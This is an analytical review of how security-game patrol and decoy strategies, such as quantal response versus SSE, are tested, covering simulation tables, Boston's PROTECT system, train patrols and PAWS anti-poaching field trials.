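### Filling a table of assumed and true models

The designer computes the best coverage under each assumed model and keeps those coverages fixed. She then lists true responses, each a rule that turns any coverage into attack probabilities, and calculates the realised value of every coverage under every rule. The results form a table with a row for each assumed model and a column for each true response.

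In the three-target game, coverage of 0.23, 0.48 and 0.29 is best against logit attackers with $\lambda = 0.76$. If the real attacker is instead $\varepsilon$-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, he picks his best target 75% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. His best target is target 2, so it draws 83% of the attacks and the other two draw 8% each. The defender's values at the three targets are −6.09, 0.64 and −6.52, so her realised value is about −0.52, compared with the predicted −0.33.

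Strategies can be compared fairly within a column of the results table, because they all face the same attacker. Differences along a row, where one strategy faces several attackers, mostly show which attackers are easier to defend against. In Rahman and colleagues' simulated network, for example, decoys placed at random score −53.94 against an attacker who also chooses at random and −97.19 against a nearly rational one.

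If one of the strategies was optimised for exactly the attacker in a column, no other strategy can score higher in that column. If one does, the table contains a mistake.

### What each kind of test can show

A test with a wrong parameter keeps the form of the model and changes a number in it, usually $\lambda$. The designer learns from it how precisely she needs to estimate that number. But all the attackers in the test still follow the same form of model. Logit attackers, for instance, split their attacks evenly among targets of equal value whatever $\lambda$ is, so varying $\lambda$ can't show how the strategy performs against people who break ties in some other way.

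A test with a wrong form replaces the whole formula. This is closer to the designer's real uncertainty, but the result depends on which attackers she includes. If a strategy does better than its rival against 12 of 18 attackers, it won't necessarily do better against two-thirds of real attackers. Adding six more attackers of a type against which it already does better would raise its share to three-quarters.

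A worst-case test searches a whole class of responses for the most harmful one, so it doesn't need a list of opponents. It gives a guarantee for that class but doesn't measure how likely the worst response is. Maximin does best on any such test that allows every possible attacker, but it did worse than quantal response in all seven of the payoff structures that Yang and colleagues tested on people.

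### Guessing λ wrongly

Rahman and colleagues ran tests of each kind on their decoy game. Their smaller network has eight machines and devices, each with a known security flaw, and the larger one adds copies of most of them to make 16. They made four games by valuing the machines in each network with two versions of CVSS, a standard score for how serious a software flaw is.

In each game they computed the best strategy for six assumed values of $\lambda$, from 0.5 to 50, and tested each strategy against logit attackers with the same six values. That gives 36 combinations per game and 144 in all. The quantal-response strategy beat the SSE strategy in every one. In the 16-machine game with the newer scores, its lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points. The table shows that lead for four of the six values:

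| Assumed λ | True λ = 0.5 | True λ = 2 | True λ = 10 | True λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

Rahman and colleagues label the rows as the true values and the columns as the assumed ones, but that can't be right, because a defender who correctly assumed $\lambda = 0.5$ would then gain 0.05, while one who wrongly assumed 10 would gain 0.17. With the labels swapped, as here, the figures for an assumed $\lambda$ of 2 also match most of those in another of their tables. The first column still breaks the rule by 0.04, so there is probably another small error in the calculations. Neither problem changes the number of wins.

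Averaged over all six attackers, the lead is largest when the assumed $\lambda$ is 5 or 10 (a little over 0.2 points) and smallest when it is 0.5 (0.12 points). Rahman and colleagues suggest 5 as a default for a defender with no data.

The 36 wins are much weaker evidence than 36 separate experiments would be, because they compare six similar strategies with almost the same SSE score each time. The SSE strategy makes five machines equally attractive to the attacker, so it earns between −77.45 and −77.41 whatever the true $\lambda$ is, about half a point less than its predicted −76.92.

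Under the older scores, the SSE strategy ties nine machines whose values to the defender range from −63.1 to −91.7, and it earns about −80. The quantal strategy for $\lambda = 2$ earns −65.5 against the attacker it was built for. Its lead is nearly 15 points under the older scores but less than half a point under the newer ones, even though the network and its flaws are the same. How much a defender gains by dropping the SSE seems to depend mainly on how unequal the tied targets are for her, and much less on her guess about $\lambda$.

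A defender who doesn't want to guess can maximise her average value over the six values of $\lambda$, or her value against the worst of them. In the 16-machine game with the newer scores, these are the results:

| Strategy | True λ = 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSE | −77.41 | −77.45 | −77.45 | −77.45 |
| Quantal response, λ = 2 | −77.36 | −77.28 | −77.15 | −77.16 |
| Best average over six λ | −77.37 | −77.30 | −77.08 | −77.06 |
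| Best worst case over six λ | −77.37 | −77.30 | −77.08 | −77.06 |

The last two strategies are nearly identical and gain at most a tenth of a point over assuming 2. The worst-case strategy even has a slightly lower worst result than the fixed one, presumably because the program maximised a smooth approximation of the minimum. Its guarantee also holds only against logit attackers, so it is much weaker than the worst-case guarantees of maximin or MATCH.

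### Changing the attacker's rule

For the harder test, Rahman and colleagues ran the strategy for $\lambda = 2$ against 18 attackers without adjusting it. These included logit and probit attackers at several noise levels, the two satisficers, three $\varepsilon$-greedy attackers, a level-1 attacker and one who chooses at random. The decoy costs differed slightly from those in the earlier tests, which changed the SSE's predicted value to −77.55.

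The quantal strategy clearly beat the SSE against 12 of the 18 attackers. It won by about 0.2 points against typical logit and probit attackers, and by up to 1.08 against the satisficer, who picks the machine worst for the defender from those that are nearly equal. It practically tied against two attackers and lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points against the other four, which were the $\varepsilon$-greedy attackers and the level-1 attacker. The pattern held in eight other versions of the game with different costs and rewards.

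The probit results suggest that the exact shape of the random errors hardly matters. The four losses are harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues attribute them to these attackers concentrating on a single best response, the case the SSE was designed for. But under the SSE strategy several machines are tied for best, so a program that simulates an $\varepsilon$-greedy attacker needs a tie-breaking rule, which the attacker's formula doesn't include.

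In the three-target game, the way ties are broken decides which coverage earns more. Against an $\varepsilon$-greedy attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the SSE coverage earns 1.68 if ties go to target 2 and −6.55 if they go to target 3, while the coverage built for logit attackers earns −0.52 either way. The SSE's narrow wins in the decoy game may also depend on a favourable tie-break. The win against the level-1 attacker certainly does, because that attacker ignores the decoys and always attacks one machine, which happens to be the one the SSE's tie-breaking rule assumes.

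### Gains of 46% to 175%

The percentages in the paper's abstract come from a different test, in which Rahman and colleagues tried five values for each of five features of the game, such as the reward for catching an attacker. In each of the 25 resulting versions, they compared the average values of the quantal and SSE strategies against four logit attackers. The quantal strategy had the higher value in all 100 comparisons, and its average gain ranged from 46% to 175% of the SSE's value.

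These figures seem inconsistent with the others. In the 16-machine game with the newer scores, the same two strategies average −77.25 and −77.44 against the same four attackers, a gain of about 0.25%. Even in the game with the large gap between tied machines, the gain is only about 18%. Yet the 25 versions include the default capture reward and the default penalty for a missed attack.

The explanation is probably how Rahman and colleagues scaled the payoffs. They rescaled each of the 25 versions separately, and a percentage gain depends on where the scale puts zero. Adding 77 to all the defender's payoffs changes no one's choices, but it turns −77.44 and −77.25 into −0.44 and −0.25, and a gain of 0.25% into one of 43%. The percentages therefore don't show how much better protected a network owner would be. The direction of the result still holds, and Rahman and colleagues say that the absolute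 margins are modest and that their main finding is consistency.

### Which attackers and rivals are missing?

Every attacker in these tests is simulated, none learns, and both networks derive from the same eight flaws. The list of attackers also leaves out SUQR. Apart from the one who chooses at random, the attackers all compare targets by some version of expected value. None avoids a valuable target just because it is well guarded, although people in the laboratory tended to. In the three-target game, leaving out SUQR attackers would have made monotonic maximin look much safer than it is.

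The choice of rival strategies matters as much. Besides the SSE, Rahman and colleagues tested only two crude strategies: placing decoys at random and putting them all on the most valuable machine. They didn't test MATCH or monotonic maximin, although they argue that beating the SSE against a hostile satisficer supports the kind of robustness that MATCH aims for.

This leaves open whether the defender needs to model quantal response or only to avoid exact ties. In the three-target game, planning for mistakes of up to 3 points did almost as well against logit attackers as the best strategy, and it required no estimate of $\lambda$. If a simple margin does as well in the decoy game, the 144 wins are mostly evidence against the SSE's tie-breaking rule.

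Tests with people also have limitations, because researchers often picked payoffs for which the strategies differed most and used online players in place of terrorists and poachers. In *Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System*, An and colleagues (2013) found that results were closer in the three payoff structures where the strategies were more alike. They relied on such an experiment, with 40 players per structure, when they chose quantal response for PROTECT, the Coast Guard's patrol program. The players started with $8 and won or lost ten cents a point.

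### Does anyone score the opponent model separately?

A strategy can earn well although its model of the opponent is poor, and MATCH earned well with no fitted model at all. Good earnings are therefore no proof that a program predicts people correctly. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, checked how often researchers test the predictions themselves. They reviewed 113 works from 1999 to 2026, mostly on programs that predict or respond to other agents, and sorted the main evaluations of 106 of them:

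| What the main evaluation measures | Works |
|---|---|
| Whether the program achieves its goal | 40 |
| What followed other people's actions in recorded data | 32 |
| What another agent thinks or feels now | 25 |
| How a real person responds to an action that the program or the experimenter chose | 9 |

Only two of the last nine compared the person's response with a forecast that used no information from after the action. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in 25 works on language models and found none that made this comparison.

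Researchers sometimes build a program that predicts its opponent's behaviour but don't report how accurate the predictions are. In 2016, for instance, He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues trained a game-playing network to predict its opponent's actions as a side task, but according to Jiang and Wang they published only the reward the program earned. Of 32 works that evaluated a program by its success, excluding those on purely physical prediction, 19 gave no score for any prediction about another agent.

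Recorded data are a poor substitute for testing a strategy against actual opponents. Jiang and Wang give the example of a negotiator who tends to make concessions when a deal is already close. A program trained on such records learns that agreement follows concessions, but not whether a concession would help in a negotiation that is going badly. Patrol records can mislead in the same way. If rangers go where they expect poachers, heavy patrols and frequent poaching will appear together even if patrols scare poachers away.

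One of the two studies that tested a forecast, by Mandel, Liu and colleagues in 2014, used an educational game that chose its next teaching step at random. As the researchers changed their model, its forecasts of learners' behaviour improved, but the reward from the teaching policy they selected with it fell. Ford and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship between accuracy and reward in network security games.

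Jiang and Wang say that their counts describe their sample, not the whole field. Language models proposed the classifications, one author checked them all, and a second author independently regraded only the decisive cases. Both works that passed were found in a late search aimed at finding such works, so an ordinary search could easily miss others. The nine studies with human responses all come from robotics or tutoring.

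Security-game experiments would probably do well by this standard. Nguyen and colleagues fitted SUQR to one set of games, then compared its predictions with people's choices in 100 new ones. The researchers chose the coverage, real people responded to it, and the model was fitted without those responses. However, the participants in these experiments were not real attackers.

### PROTECT in the port of Boston

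PROTECT has planned Coast Guard patrols in Boston since April 2011. Its designers had no record of attacks to estimate $\lambda$ from. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) explain in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* that Coast Guard experts ruled out both random and perfectly rational attackers. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with $\lambda = 4$ already concentrates on a single target, so the designers settled on a range from 0.5 to 4. They then chose 1.5 as the assumed value because the strategy built for it had the best average over that range.

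The designers tested the strategy in simulation against attackers with $\lambda$ between 0 and 6. It beat a plan for perfectly rational attackers throughout the range from 0.5 to 4, as expected, since they had selected it for its average performance over that range. But that plan was a stronger competitor than its counterpart in the decoy game. The designers treated Boston as a zero-sum game, so planning for a perfect best response gave the maximin strategy, which has a worst-case guarantee.

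Further tests added other kinds of error, with 200 random samples each. In one, the real coverage of a target could be up to 10 or 20 percentage points above or below the plan, as might happen if a boat crew were called away. The quantal strategy did better than the maximin strategy at every $\lambda$ tested. The maximin strategy leaves several targets tied for worst. In a zero-sum game, these ties do no harm if patrols run exactly to plan, but here they did, because the more targets are tied, the more likely it is that one of them loses coverage. The quantal strategy usually has only one worst target.

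Errors in the attacker's observations unexpectedly made the quantal strategy earn more. Shieh and colleagues explain this with an example in which the attacker's errors can help the defender but can't hurt her. Two targets are worth −2 and −1 to her when attacked, and an attacker who judges the coverage correctly attacks the first. If he overestimates the first target's coverage, he may switch to the second, which is better for her. If he underestimates it, he still attacks the first.

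The Coast Guard also assessed the real patrols itself. Before PROTECT, crews patrolled much less on one day of the week and much more on another, and on some days they visited less valuable areas more often than valuable ones. Afterwards both patterns largely disappeared. Although the number of boats and crews hadn't changed, a team of mock attackers judged that the port's deterrent effect had grown. Crews began to report illicit activity, having made no documented reports of it before, and port businesses said the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere.

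This is encouraging evidence for the project as a whole, but several things changed at once. The Coast Guard redrew the patrol areas and developed new tactics, and the mock attackers gave crews better guidance on how to patrol. The mock attackers had also helped persuade the designers to drop the assumption of perfect rationality, so they weren't independent judges. Crews may have reported more illicit activity because they were more alert. Most importantly, the new schedules were compared with schedules made by people. Any program that randomises patrols and favours valuable targets, even one that assumes perfect best response, would have removed the weekly pattern.

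### Field trials on trains

Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2009) warned in *Beyond Runtimes and Optimality* that controlled tests may be impossible once a security system is in use. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* they added that the usual substitutes, such as proofs that a solution is optimal, may be largely irrelevant. A coverage can be proved optimal against a modelled attacker even if no real attacker behaves like the model.

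*Security Games in the Field* gives two reasons for the shortage of field experiments. Nobody can run a controlled trial against real terrorists, and practical limits on patrols make it hard to compare two schedules side by side. Researchers can avoid the first problem on public transport by testing against fare evaders, who are numerous and not very dangerous. The paper introduces MOPSS, a program that schedules patrols on a train line against fare evasion, terrorism and other crime, with a separate model for each.

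In a 21-day experiment on fare evasion, MOPSS did significantly better than random schedules that officers supplemented with their knowledge of the current situation. In an eight-hour counter-terrorism exercise, 80 officers patrolled ten stations, and MOPSS schedules provided a better security presence than schedules made by people, but the comparison did not involve attackers.

*Game-Theoretic Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave and colleagues, 2014) describes a related experiment on Los Angeles Metro trains as one of the first controlled field tests of security games. Its new model accounts for interruptions to the patrol, such as an officer stopping to make an arrest and missing the next train, but doesn't model how passengers choose. These trials suggest that game-theoretic scheduling can work better than what transit police would otherwise use, but none of them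 compared two models of the same offender.

### Field trials in wildlife parks

PAWS, the program for anti-poaching patrols, has had more field testing. In its first trial, rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park visited two rarely patrolled areas where the program predicted poaching. *AI for Social Impact* reports that they found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91% of earlier months. In a later eight-month trial, rangers visited 27 areas and found ten times as many snares per kilometre where the predicted threat was high as where it was low.

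*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes similar trials in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. The researchers chose areas with little previous patrolling and didn't tell rangers which ones the program rated as risky. The table gives the share of patrolled 1 km² squares where rangers found signs of poaching. The last two columns give the number of such squares divided by the distance rangers covered.

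| Trial | High risk | Medium | Low | Per 100 km, high | Per 100 km, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 33% | 24% | 20% | 8.4 | 15.9 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 47% | 21% | 8% | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 33% | 13% | 0% | 13.5 | 0 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 32% | 8% | 0% | 9.8 | 0 |

In the first trial, the ranking reverses after adjusting for the distance rangers covered. They covered about 4 km per square in the high-risk areas and 1.3 km in the low-risk ones, perhaps because they had their own ideas about where to look, and rangers find more when they search farther. Only two low-risk squares had any signs of poaching, so the reversal could easily be chance. The Cambodian trials are more convincing. In the first of them, rangers put nearly equal effort into each type of area, and in both trials they found no poaching where the program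 predicted little.

These trials test whether PAWS can predict where snares are. To choose a patrol strategy, rangers also need to predict how poachers will respond when patrols move, and an accurate map of current poaching doesn't guarantee that this prediction is right. The trials also did not compare a patrol plan based on PAWS with one based on another model of poachers.

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* does report that taking uncertainty into account increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%, but this is a calculation and not a field result. If $g_v(c_v)$ is the predicted chance of finding poaching in square $v$ with patrol effort $c_v$, and $\nu_v(c_v)$ is the uncertainty of that prediction, the cautious plan maximises the sum over all squares of

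$$g_v(c_v) - \beta\, g_v(c_v)\,\nu_v(c_v),$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. The researchers then scored both the cautious plan and the ordinary one with this same formula. Apart from approximation errors, the cautious plan couldn't lose.

Comparisons with a park's own past are also unreliable because other things, such as the number of rangers, can change too. In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed over 1,000 snares instead of the usual two or three hundred, but the number of rangers had more than doubled between 2016 and 2018. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* warns that factors like this may partly explain the success of the first Ugandan trial. The same caution applies to a reserve in Jilin, China, where, according to *Conservation tools*, rangers on an optimised route found 42 snares in December 2019, significantly more than on earlier patrols. In Malaysia, a trial of patrol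 routes from the game-theoretic part of PAWS found signs of people and animals, but *AI for Social Impact* mentions no comparison.

Even a fair comparison of snare counts might favour the wrong strategy. *Detecting deterrence from patrol data* points out that rangers find only a small share of snares and arrest few hunters, so patrols presumably work mainly by deterring poachers. A very effective strategy could therefore lead to fewer finds than one that poachers have learned to ignore.

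Measuring animal populations would avoid this problem, but few studies have done it well enough. Rytwinski, Pickles and colleagues (2026), in *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation*, screened 57 studies of patrols in Africa, Asia and Latin America and could use only 15. Wildlife was somewhat more abundant where or when rangers patrolled, though usually other measures were in place too. The studies were too weakly designed to confirm that the patrols were the cause, and detecting the much smaller difference between two patrol strategies would require even better data.
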